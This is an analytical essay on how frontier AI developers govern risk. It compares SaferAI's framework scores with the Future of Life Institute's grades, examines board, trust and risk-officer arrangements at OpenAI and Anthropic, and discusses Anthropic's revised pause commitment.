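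Companies can also tailor their frameworks to the scoring criteria. SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which then received the second-highest governance score of the 12. The researchers disclose this, and the advice may well have improved G42's governance. But people who know the criteria know which sentences earn points, so the score is weaker evidence about how G42 makes decisions.

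To try to prevent this, *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* instructed its scorer, a language model, to give no credit for polish, length, confidence or governance documents alone. Governance activity counted only if it improved something such as escalation or the quality of decisions, and a claim to reduce risk also needed a mechanism that made harm less likely or less severe. Under such a rule, a developer that announced a risk committee would get no credit for it until it explained which decisions the committee could change. The score would still depend on explanations, though, which a skilled writer could also supply.

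### Standards borrowed from other industries

SaferAI's criteria come from industries such as banking, aviation and nuclear power. Critics can object that young AI companies shouldn't have to be governed like banks, especially as the evidence that risk committees and risk officers made banks safer is mixed. Nobody has measured how much these practices reduce risk at AI developers, so the weights can't be based on measured effects.

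The criteria don't match banking exactly either. Half of the board oversight score is for a governing body outside the board, such as a trust. A developer that fully copied the American rules for bank risk committees but had no such body could score at most 50% for oversight.

Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose an aspirational standard because regulators and investors may expect the same assurance from AI developers as from other high-risk industries. They accept that low scores may be natural in a young field, but they distinguish governance from risk analysis, where the necessary methods may not exist yet. Board committees, risk officers and internal audit have long existed elsewhere, so a developer could adopt them without new research.

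They support this with a "peer ceiling", which combines the best score that any of the 12 companies achieved on each criterion and is 75% for governance. Every provision behind that figure is already in some company's framework, so it is hard to argue that companies can't write such commitments. This doesn't show that one company could carry out all of them. The researchers suggest that companies behind the frontier may publish ambitious commitments more easily because they face less pressure to implement them.

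The researchers respond to the objection that companies may do more than they publish by saying that the criteria cover practices companies ought to document publicly. If a framework is meant to let outsiders hold the company to account, omitting a practice is a fault in the framework, whatever the company does internally. This is a good defence of the scores as grades for documents, but they are less reliable as grades for governance. A developer with a strict but unpublished release committee would get zero for it, while one with a well-described committee that never meets could get 90%. The researchers concede that they may underrate the first kind of company and overrate the second, and that outsiders cannot tell them apart without independent audits.

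## What have the scores of 2025 and 2026 found?

In July 2024, a few months before SaferAI published its first ratings, Robinson and Ginns of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published *Transforming risk governance at frontier AI companies*. According to SaferAI's researchers, it identified weak governance structures as a common gap. The Centre followed it in 2025 with *Why frontier AI safety frameworks need to include risk governance*. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute have since rated developers' risk governance with numerical scores and letter grades.

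### SaferAI's results for twelve companies

The scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* run from 7% to 49% for risk governance, with a median of 20%.

| Company | Risk governance | All four components |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 34% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 18% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 16% |
| Amazon | 21% | 18% |
| Naver | 18% | 10% |
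| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Meta | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 20% |
| Magic | 10% | 11% |
| Cohere | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 18% |

The medians for the other three components are 16%, 17% and 21%, so governance is not unusually weak for these documents. The companies with the most capable models do not reliably score higher. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all fall below the median, while G42 comes second.

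Companies describe how they will make decisions in much more detail than who will check them. Ten of the 12 score at least 50% for their go/no-go rules on developing or releasing a model. But nine companies score zero for having a management risk committee, eight score zero for an executive risk officer, and seven score zero for internal audit. The only substantial score for a risk officer is Anthropic's 75%, given for its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant training and release decisions. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this officer belongs to the first line or the second. An officer who approves releases and also oversees compliance with the policy would be doing the work of both lines.

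The researchers conclude that no company has a central risk function coordinating all its AI risk management. NVIDIA scores highest, at 50%, because it mentions teams with the authority to intervene, though it doesn't specify their roles. Naver scores 25%, Magic 10%, and every other company zero.

### The peer ceiling

No company reaches 50% for governance, but combining the best score any company received on each criterion gives a "peer ceiling" of 75%. The scores used to calculate that ceiling are below.

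| Heading and weight | Best score on each criterion | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making (25%) | Risk owners 75% (Microsoft); management committee 90% (G42); go/no-go rules 75% (six companies); escalation 75% (NVIDIA) | 78.8% |
| Advice and challenge (20%) | Risk officer 75% (Anthropic); advisory committee 90% (OpenAI); risk tracking 75% (OpenAI, NVIDIA); challenge to managers 50% (OpenAI, G42, NVIDIA); risk reports 75% (Anthropic, OpenAI); central risk function 50% (NVIDIA) | 69.2% |
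| Audit (20%) | Internal audit 50% (Microsoft); external auditors 90% (G42) | 70% |
| Board oversight (20%) | Board committee 90% (OpenAI, Naver); body outside the board 75% (Anthropic) | 82.5% |
| Culture (10%) | Tone from the top 50% (four companies); risk culture 75% (NVIDIA); speak-up culture 90% (Anthropic, G42) | 71.7% |
| Transparency (5%) | Reporting on risks 75% (four companies); on governance structure 90% (Microsoft); information sharing 90% (Anthropic, G42) | 85% |

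The weighted total is

0.25 × 78.8 + 0.2 × (69.2 + 70 + 82.5) + 0.1 × 71.7 + 0.05 × 85 ≈ 75%

A company could reach this score by copying passages from only five frameworks: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, G42 and NVIDIA.

For governance, the ceiling is 55 percentage points above the median, the widest gap of the four components. For risk analysis and evaluation, the ceiling is 39%, which is 22 points above the median. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the problem in governance may be adoption, since companies can borrow practices from older industries, while risk analysis may need new methods. If so, low governance scores could reflect companies' choices rather than limits on what they can do.

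The gap is a poor measure of how much safer companies could become. Stelling and colleagues say the safety benefit depends on whether better frameworks go with lower risk, and that it is unclear whether a practice that works at one company would work at another. The practices may also overlap. A company that adopted G42's management committee, OpenAI's advisory group, Anthropic's risk officer and Naver's board committee would have four bodies looking at the same release, and some companies may have left one out because another already did its job.

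The ceiling may also be too high because the best of 12 scores is likely to be one that the scorers set too high by mistake. If all the companies deserved the same score and each score had a random error of 15 points, the highest of the 12 would be about 24 points too high on average. Such errors could inflate the ceiling on criteria where the companies are close together, but they can't explain why G42 has 90% for a management committee and nine others have zero. Leaving out G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write, lowers the ceiling to about 70%. The median of the remaining companies is 18%, so most of the gap remains.

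### Scores that fell

xAI and Google DeepMind scored noticeably lower for governance in the paper than in SaferAI's *Indicator Risk Governance*, from July 2025. xAI fell from 23% to 16%, and Google DeepMind from 16% to 12%. Both had published new versions of their frameworks in the meantime. The other three companies' scores barely changed.

xAI had committed in February 2025 to having outsiders test its safeguards. In the August version it wrote only that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, and this too became something it "may" do. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three internal councils with a role in its decisions. The newer one refers to an "appropriate governance function", and its score for advice and challenge fell accordingly.

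These scores are also dated. Anthropic's 49% is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it replaced in February 2026. SaferAI updated its public ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the paper's figures describe earlier documents. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* mentions a separate UC Berkeley risk-management assessment of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from April 2026.

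### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The governance and accountability grades below come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), its December *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), and the July 2026 edition.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- | B- | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C- | C+ | C | Yes |
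| Google DeepMind | D | C- | C- | Yes |
| Meta | D- | D | D+ | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D+ | D- | No |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ | D | F | Yes |
| xAI | C- | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D+ | D | F | No |
| Mistral | – | – | F | No |

The reasons mostly concern whistleblowing, the domain's main subject. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy. Google DeepMind and Meta gave the institute details of theirs in the survey or had published something related, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. Reviewers liked that some policies offer several reporting channels and cover AI-specific concerns, such as a breach of the safety framework or a misleading statement to a regulator. They were much less impressed by what happens after someone files a report. Even the best companies score zero or close to it on standards for investigations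 and on who runs the system and checks its quality.

Reviewers also judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud had acted inconsistently with their policies, citing an allegedly retaliatory firing at OpenAI, complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind, and retaliation at Alibaba Cloud against someone who had reported a sexual assault.

Between December 2025 and July 2026, two companies' grades rose, five fell, and Google DeepMind's did not change. Some of these changes have a plausible explanation. In December, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic had promised to publish its whistleblower policy soon, and Anthropic has since done so. Meta skipped the survey for the December edition but answered the next one, and its grade rose. xAI answered the December survey but skipped the next one, and its grade fell to an F.

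The institute writes that its assessment of the lowest-scoring companies "turned largely on absence of evidence", and reviewers disagreed about how to treat that absence. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation there either. Two reviewers may have the same information about a little-known company and still give it a D and an F. DeepSeek's drop from D+ to F over a year could therefore reflect reviewers judging missing evidence more harshly, more than any change at DeepSeek. Two reviewers also left the panel and one joined, which may have moved the averages.

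Converted to numbers, the grades of the five companies that answered the survey average about 1.6 (between a C- and a D+), and those of the other four average about 0.2. Companies with good policies may be more willing to answer, or answering may give reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack. Answering doesn't guarantee a good grade, since Z.ai answered and got an F.

### Where the two instruments disagree

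Five companies appear in both assessments. The institute's grade for safety frameworks is also relevant because that domain includes its "Risk Governance" indicator.

| Company | SaferAI: risk governance | Institute: governance and accountability | Institute: safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B | B- |
| OpenAI | 35% | C | C+ |
| xAI | 16% | F | D |
| Meta | 15% | D+ | C- |
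| Google DeepMind | 12% | C- | C |

Both rankings put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they order the other three companies in reverse. The rank correlation is 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. Two random orderings of five companies would agree at least this well about one time in six. The reversal means little, because SaferAI's scores for the bottom three are only 4 points apart, which is within the scoring error.

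xAI looks like the sharpest contradiction. SaferAI gave it 50% for risk culture and the institute gave it an F for governance. But risk culture carries only 3.3% of SaferAI's governance score. xAI earned its 50% partly by writing that it might survey employees for their views on future developments in AI. It also got 50% for tone from the top and 75% for speak-up culture, so the three culture criteria supply almost 6 of the 16 points in its total.

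Both assessments faulted xAI on who holds authority over risk. SaferAI gave it zero for a management risk committee, a risk officer, reports to senior management and the board, and a central risk function. The institute's reviewers complained that xAI had no defined decision-making authority and no advisory, audit or oversight body, and these gaps contributed to its D for safety frameworks.

A narrower disagreement remains about whistleblowing at xAI, though the two ratings can both be accurate because they assess different things. SaferAI gave xAI 75% for promising in its framework to protect employees who report noncompliance, including to government agencies. The institute looks for a published policy and evidence that staff can safely use it. It gave xAI a bad grade because the company had neither published a policy nor answered the latest survey.

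Google DeepMind shows the opposite pattern, with the lowest of the five SaferAI scores and the third-best governance grade. The institute's reviewers had seen details of its whistleblower policy, which SaferAI would have ignored because the policy isn't in the framework. The reviewers were almost as critical of the company's decision-making as SaferAI was. They said it was unclear which internal body could halt a release independently of the executives, and they recommended a risk officer and an independent audit.

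SaferAI and the institute asked different questions about OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and recommends next steps. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for the group itself and 50% for the ability to challenge management, because OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group. The institute's main governance recommendation to OpenAI was to remove the leaders' power to override the group. In the example of the release nine days away, such a group could have told the product executive that 97% protection was too low, and the executive could still have gone ahead.

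Stelling and colleagues expect such differences. They note that they gave Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 21%, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring released models, but AI Lab Watch and the institute also count published research and reports on individual models.

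### When silence is evidence

Most of the zeros in SaferAI's results mean that the researchers found no mention of a practice. This is good evidence that the practice doesn't exist only when a developer that had it would probably have mentioned it.

The difference is whether a company that had the practice would have mentioned it. Call that probability m, and suppose that companies without the practice never claim to have it. Then

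odds of absence after silence = odds before × 1 / (1 − m)

If we start with a 50% chance that a developer lacks a practice, its silence about the practice raises that chance to 91% if m is 0.9, but only to 56% if m is 0.2. Nobody has measured m for any governance practice, though there are reasons to think it varies a lot.

| Practice | Frameworks at zero | Would a company that had it have mentioned it? |
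|---|---|---|
| Management risk committee | 9 of 12 | Probably. Most frameworks already explain how the company decides on releases, so a committee that took part would naturally appear there |
| Executive risk officer | 8 of 12 | Probably, if the officer dealt with AI, though perhaps under another title |
| Central risk function | 9 of 12 | Uncertain. A large company may have one for all its risks and see no reason to describe it in an AI policy |
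| Internal audit | 7 of 12 | Often not. Audit departments at listed companies are so ordinary that the framework's writers may not have thought of them |

Internal audit is the clearest case of a misleading zero. Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA and Naver all scored zero, although they are listed companies, where internal audit is standard. Microsoft got the highest score, 50%, for stating that its framework falls under the company's wider governance procedures, "including independent internal audit". Stelling and colleagues were unsure whether this covered AI risks or only procedural compliance. The other four could perhaps have truthfully written the same sentence and scored 50% without changing their practices. Their zeros suggest that auditing AI risk was not a prominent part of their frameworks, which is a narrower claim than having no internal audit, and probably a more useful one.

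Parent companies cause a similar difficulty. Google DeepMind describes its framework as a complement to Google's existing AI responsibility and safety practices, so some of what readers are looking for may be in another document. A score of zero is therefore weaker evidence of a gap at Google DeepMind than at a small independent developer such as Magic, which has no parent company to supply a risk department.

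The scorers looked at what people do, so differences in names matter less here than they would in a search for job titles. They counted G42's "Frontier AI Governance Board" as a management risk committee, and gave Cohere a score of 25% for having a risk officer because its chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist. This approach doesn't work when the wording is generic. Google DeepMind replaced its three named councils with an "appropriate governance function", which left the scorers nothing to match against their criteria, though the councils may have continued to meet. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying its public document, or do the opposite. Companies also have a legal reason to be vague, since detailed commitments can expose them to liability.

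Stelling and colleagues don't always keep this distinction. In their conclusion, they first call independent oversight mechanisms "largely undocumented", and in the next sentence they write that most companies "have not established" risk officers, board risk committees or internal audit functions with explicit responsibility for AI safety. Their evidence supports the first wording. The second is more plausible because it is limited to explicit responsibility for AI safety, but someone would have to look inside the companies to confirm it.

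A company's failure to disclose a policy is stronger evidence that it has none if someone has asked the company directly. The institute sent Mistral its survey and, according to its president, Max Tegmark, contacted the company "many, many times" without receiving an answer. When the news agency AFP asked Mistral about its last place in the index, the company replied that the index does not suit its approach to developing models, as reported in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, so its objection is reasonable for some of the technical indicators, such as whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards. The objection is much weaker for governance, because a company with open models also has employees who may need to report a problem. The reported reply does not mention a whistleblower policy,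 which suggests that Mistral may not have one, though AFP may not have printed the whole reply.

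## Which governance bodies do the leading developers have?

When Schuett looked at public information about frontier AI developers in 2024, they did not seem to have a board risk committee, a chief risk officer (CRO) or an internal audit team, or to use the Three Lines Model. He found unusual arrangements at two of them. A non-profit governed OpenAI's commercial arm and owned all the arm's returns above a certain threshold, and Anthropic had a Long-Term Benefit Trust that could elect and remove some of its directors.

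OpenAI and Anthropic have since published much more about who decides what. OpenAI now has a board committee for safety, and Anthropic has an officer with some of the duties of a chief risk officer. Neither company's framework describes an audit team that is independent of senior management and reports to the board.

### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. After criticism inside the company and a public outcry, some of the directors had to resign, and Altman returned within days. According to press reports, the directors felt he had withheld important information from them and even lied. Schuett warns against relying too heavily on these reports, because many details were not public.

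The directors had about as much formal power as a board can have, since they could replace the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did. By their reported account, they lacked reliable information about the company from anyone but him. Either they were right about Altman and had been overseeing the company with a false picture of it, or they were wrong and dismissed him over a misunderstanding that an independent person might have cleared up. Internal auditors might have helped in either case.

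Dismissing the chief executive is also too drastic for most disagreements about safety. The power to delay a single release is more practical. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published shortly after the crisis, allowed the board to overrule management. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* that in September 2024 the company turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent board committee with the authority to delay launches over safety concerns.

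### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several departments, reviews whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group may recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). Under the updated *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

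If the leaders reject the group's advice, the committee can still delay the release, whereas nobody could stop the executive in the fictional company. But with nine days to go, the committee would need to hear about the dispute quickly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document from May 2026, sets no deadline for telling the committee about a rejection. It also doesn't name an officer who must regularly report to the committee on how much risk the company is taking.

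OpenAI wrote the second framework to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, so the framework divides responsibility by territory. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's directors oversee risk for EU purposes. It is unclear how much they could do about a worldwide release that leaders in California had already approved.

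Many people may propose changes to this framework, including the advisory group, the head of safety systems, the chief compliance officer and the executives. The legal department runs the process and presents important changes to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring their approval. OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons for them within 30 days.

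OpenAI's independent checks are strongest in information security, where outside firms audit its controls against recognised standards. Those audits could reveal that too many employees have access to a model's weights, but not that an executive ignored a bad test result. For safety tests, OpenAI writes only that it "may" consult outside evaluators and other experts. It assesses its own framework at least once a year. In December 2025, OpenAI also announced the Frontier Risk Council, which Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, described as an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders. The council can therefore challenge managers but not overrule them.

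Even a recent framework can be out of date. In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports. Schuett had considered this team when he looked for a central risk function in 2024. OpenAI's framework, published three months before the change, lists the head of preparedness among the people who may propose amendments. The team's work may continue elsewhere in the company, but it is now harder for outsiders to find out who does it.

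### Who decides at Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, centres on a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. The report assesses the dangers of Anthropic's models and explains whether the models' benefits justify those dangers. Staff experts draft it and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with plans to develop or release models.

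The Responsible Scaling Officer also oversees the policy, interprets it and receives reports of possible breaches. This gives the officer a much more direct say over releases than OpenAI's advisory group. However, the policy doesn't specify who the officer reports to, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. The officer's veto is a weak check if the chief executive can replace the officer with someone more agreeable.

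The board and the Trust receive the report, the decisions and the internal criticism promptly after the chief executive and the officer have approved them. Directors can see from the criticism what worried the staff, not only what management concluded, but they usually learn of a decision after it is final. At the release pace Gomez and colleagues cite, one or two major models could come out between reports six months apart. Anthropic promises to publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but its policy requires it to notify the board only about Risk Reports.

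Directors also get information from staff complaints. Employees can report a suspected breach anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't answer to that officer. The board gets a quarterly summary of complaints and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk. If a complaint concerns the officer, employees must have the option of sending it to a director.

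About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not assess whether the decisions were sensible. Outside experts must also publicly review a Risk Report if it covers a model that could automate AI research and if it leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. These experts may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone who works there. They receive a nearly complete copy of the report and have 30 days to comment.

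Anthropic's closest equivalent to an internal audit is a regular "internal review" of how it carries out the policy. The policy doesn't specify who does the review or require them to be independent. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) reports that an earlier review found it had finished one round of tests three days late during the first year, and had run some tests without basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic concluded that these lapses posed minimal risk. The company deserves credit for publishing them, but it also found the lapses itself, judged how serious they were and wrote the new rules that resolved some of them.

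At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board must approve them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Requiring board approval is a stronger safeguard than the oversight by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. However, the Trust has only a right to be consulted.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

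Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. This legal form lets directors weigh stockholders' financial interests together with the company's mission and the interests of people its conduct affects (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Directors can therefore put safety before profit, but investors who elect them may choose people unwilling to do so.

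The Trust is meant to address this. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust has five trustees with backgrounds in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy, and its rules are designed to keep them free of financial interests in the company. It holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some directors, and the number rises as Anthropic reaches certain dates and funding milestones. The Trust has used this power. For example, Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan to the board. He is chief executive of the drug company Novartis and has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines.

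Version 3.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in April 2026, expanded the Trust's role in risk oversight. It entitled the Trust to regular briefings, let it request an outside review of a Risk Report, and required it to approve the choice of reviewers. The requirements for internal review, however, became weaker. In February, version 3.0 had required "separate internal reviewers" to look for weaknesses in each Risk Report. By July, the policy required only that Anthropic solicit internal feedback, though separate reviewers may still do the work.

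### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, are listed companies, so they have conventional governance bodies that OpenAI and Anthropic may lack. These include internal audit and the audit committee of independent directors that American stock exchange rules require. Outsiders know much less about whether these bodies examine dangerous AI models or mainly deal with accounts, privacy and fraud.

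The main uncertainty about Google DeepMind, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers raised, is who could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Alphabet's directors presumably could, but the published assessments do not identify anyone who must tell them about a bad test result.

Microsoft documents more than the other three companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave it the highest score for naming risk owners, the people responsible for each risk. It was also the only one of the four to receive any score for a risk officer, though it mentioned only a related role and didn't describe it in detail. Microsoft also states that its framework falls under internal audit, which gives its auditors at least some basis for examining AI. None of this establishes who could veto a release over the objections of the executives in charge of the product.

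Meta's framework mentioned neither a risk officer nor internal audit. The institute's reviewers recommended that Meta establish a way to audit its safety framework. An existing audit department could probably do the audit if the board's audit committee asked, because the work would mostly require access to records and staff.

At xAI, the reviewers found no procedure connecting a dangerous test result to a decision about release. In the fictional example, a score of 66% would exceed the 60% threshold without anyone having to act. Who has a veto matters less if nothing prompts anyone to use it. The reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

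It is also hard to tell from the published assessments who may change these four companies' frameworks. The SaferAI researchers point out that when a company weakens a commitment without a record of the change and its reasons, outsiders cannot easily distinguish a sensible adjustment from a retreat. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to publish such a record.

### The standard bodies at six developers

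The table is based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own frameworks and on SaferAI's reading of the other four companies' frameworks. "Not in framework" means only that the framework did not mention the body, and "unclear" means that outside assessments do not settle the question.

| Company | Date of source | Board risk committee | Chief risk officer | Internal audit | Central risk function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
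| OpenAI | May 2026 | Documented | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Not found | Partly documented | Partly documented | Not found |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | Unclear | Not in framework | Unclear | Not in framework |
| Microsoft | 2025 | Unclear | Partly documented | Partly documented | Not in framework |
| Meta | 2025 | Unclear | Not in framework | Not in framework | Not in framework |
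| xAI | 2025 | Unclear | Not in framework | Unclear | Not in framework |

OpenAI's entry for a board committee shows the clearest change since Schuett's observation. Under its policy, Anthropic sends Risk Reports to the whole board instead of a committee, which could work just as well if the directors have the time and expertise. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer counts only partly as a CRO because the job covers catastrophic risks from AI, while a CRO is responsible for all of a company's risks.

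The column for the central risk function, the team meant to notice when problems in different departments combine, has the fewest entries. A large company may have such a team without mentioning it in its AI framework, but OpenAI and Anthropic have less excuse for omitting it because AI is their main business.

### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

The power to change a safety framework can matter more than any power the framework grants. Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares the old and new policies.

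Anthropic's old promise had an exception. The original 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception, letting the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers had understood the promise as binding.

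Readers still disagree about what the company had promised. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter quoted an earlier explanation that developers would delay "if needed" to get safeguards ready. The commenter conceded that this did not explicitly promise to pause even if others did not, but thought it would be odd to read it as containing the exception "unless other groups are not also delaying".

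In the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses that lead. If all competitors with comparable models can make such an argument, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. If only one competitor has a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

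That leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic considers such a race likely enough to prepare for, and it is probably when keeping a promise to pause would put the company at the greatest disadvantage. Since April, the policy has made clear that Anthropic remains free to pause in any circumstances. Companies are nearly always free to pause, so the clarification adds little unless someone inside the company can insist on a pause.

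#### Who approved the change, and why

Schuett described the original policy as requiring the board's approval for updates, and version 3.0 keeps this rule, with the Trust consulted. Anthropic (2026) explained its reasons at length in its announcement but did not report how the directors voted or what the trustees advised, so outsiders cannot judge how hard the directors or trustees questioned the proposal.

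Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its danger thresholds had turned out much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

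Anthropic also presented pausing as a collective action problem. It argued that if it stopped while careless developers continued, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that a company has a reason not to admit reaching a threshold if that threshold triggers a very expensive pause.

On 10 February, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. Reaching it would have required the company to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic admitted that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and more subjective, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one. The published facts fit both a supporter's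 view that the old threshold had stopped being useful and a critic's view that the company moved it when a model came close.

#### The critics' case

Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the change. They argue that breaking a public promise to pause exposes a company to scrutiny and possibly regulation, while pausing sends a credible warning. They expect a report that admits to unacceptable risk while defending a release to have less effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding Anthropic's new reports, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". They suggest that Anthropic could at least require the board's consent before releasing models above a certain level of ability.

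They became more positive after studying the policy closely. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. Existing safeguards also stayed in place. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were harsher, calling the industry's retreat from pause promises a "moving goalpost" and recommending that Anthropic reverse its change.

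The collective action argument is a strong reason not to promise an unconditional pause, but a weaker reason to leave ordinary decisions to the chief executive and one officer, because requiring the board's consent wouldn't put Anthropic behind competitors unless the board refused. The new policy does require such consent in one case. If a decision to go ahead depends largely on the argument that competitors already create similar risks, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. This gives the Trust a veto in one of the most important cases. But the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy, so a person who would need the approval may also decide whether the rule applies.

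Anthropic followed a much better procedure than the executive who raised a threshold from 60% to 70% to meet a release date. Its board had to approve the change, and the company published the new text with its reasons. But the trustees, whose role is to balance the public's interests with the stockholders', had no power to block the change.

#### Pause promises at other companies

OpenAI has also made some of its promises depend on what competitors do. Fortune (2025) reported that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework left OpenAI the option of releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk". Its newer framework for regulators has a firmer rule against deploying a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but OpenAI decides what level is acceptable.

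According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three did so on the condition that other developers in several countries stop at the same time, under terms everyone could verify. The institute notes that none of the proposals specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would settle disputes. A company has to answer the same questions in its own framework, where they are much easier to settle than among several countries.

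### Can the Trust replace conventional bodies?

The Trust influences who sits on the board, and so how much the directors care about harm to outsiders, while conventional bodies such as internal audit and a CRO influence how much the directors know. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more independent boards did no better in the financial crisis, which suggests that conventional oversight isn't enough if directors mainly want higher returns. OpenAI's crisis suggests that a board with an unusual mission can still be badly informed.

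A calculation can make the difference clearer. Take again the managers who detect and report either 90% or 30% of unsafe releases, when one planned release in ten is unsafe. After an all-clear, the risk is about 1% with the good managers and 7% with the bad ones. Directors who think both kinds equally likely would expect the managers to miss 40% of unsafe releases on average, and would estimate the risk as

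(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4%

Suppose directors chosen by investors would stop a release if the risk was above 20%, and directors chosen by a trust would stop it above 5%. Without an auditor, both boards approve every release that the managers have cleared. The trust's directors would refuse the releases with a 7% risk, but they can't tell which ones those are. If an auditor tells them how good the managers' tests are, they stop those releases, while the investors' directors still approve them. In this example, neither the trust nor the auditor makes any difference alone.

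These limits are invented, and real directors don't have exact ones. A trust could also help without an auditor if its directors ask harder questions. An auditor could help a board chosen by investors when test results are bad enough to threaten the company.

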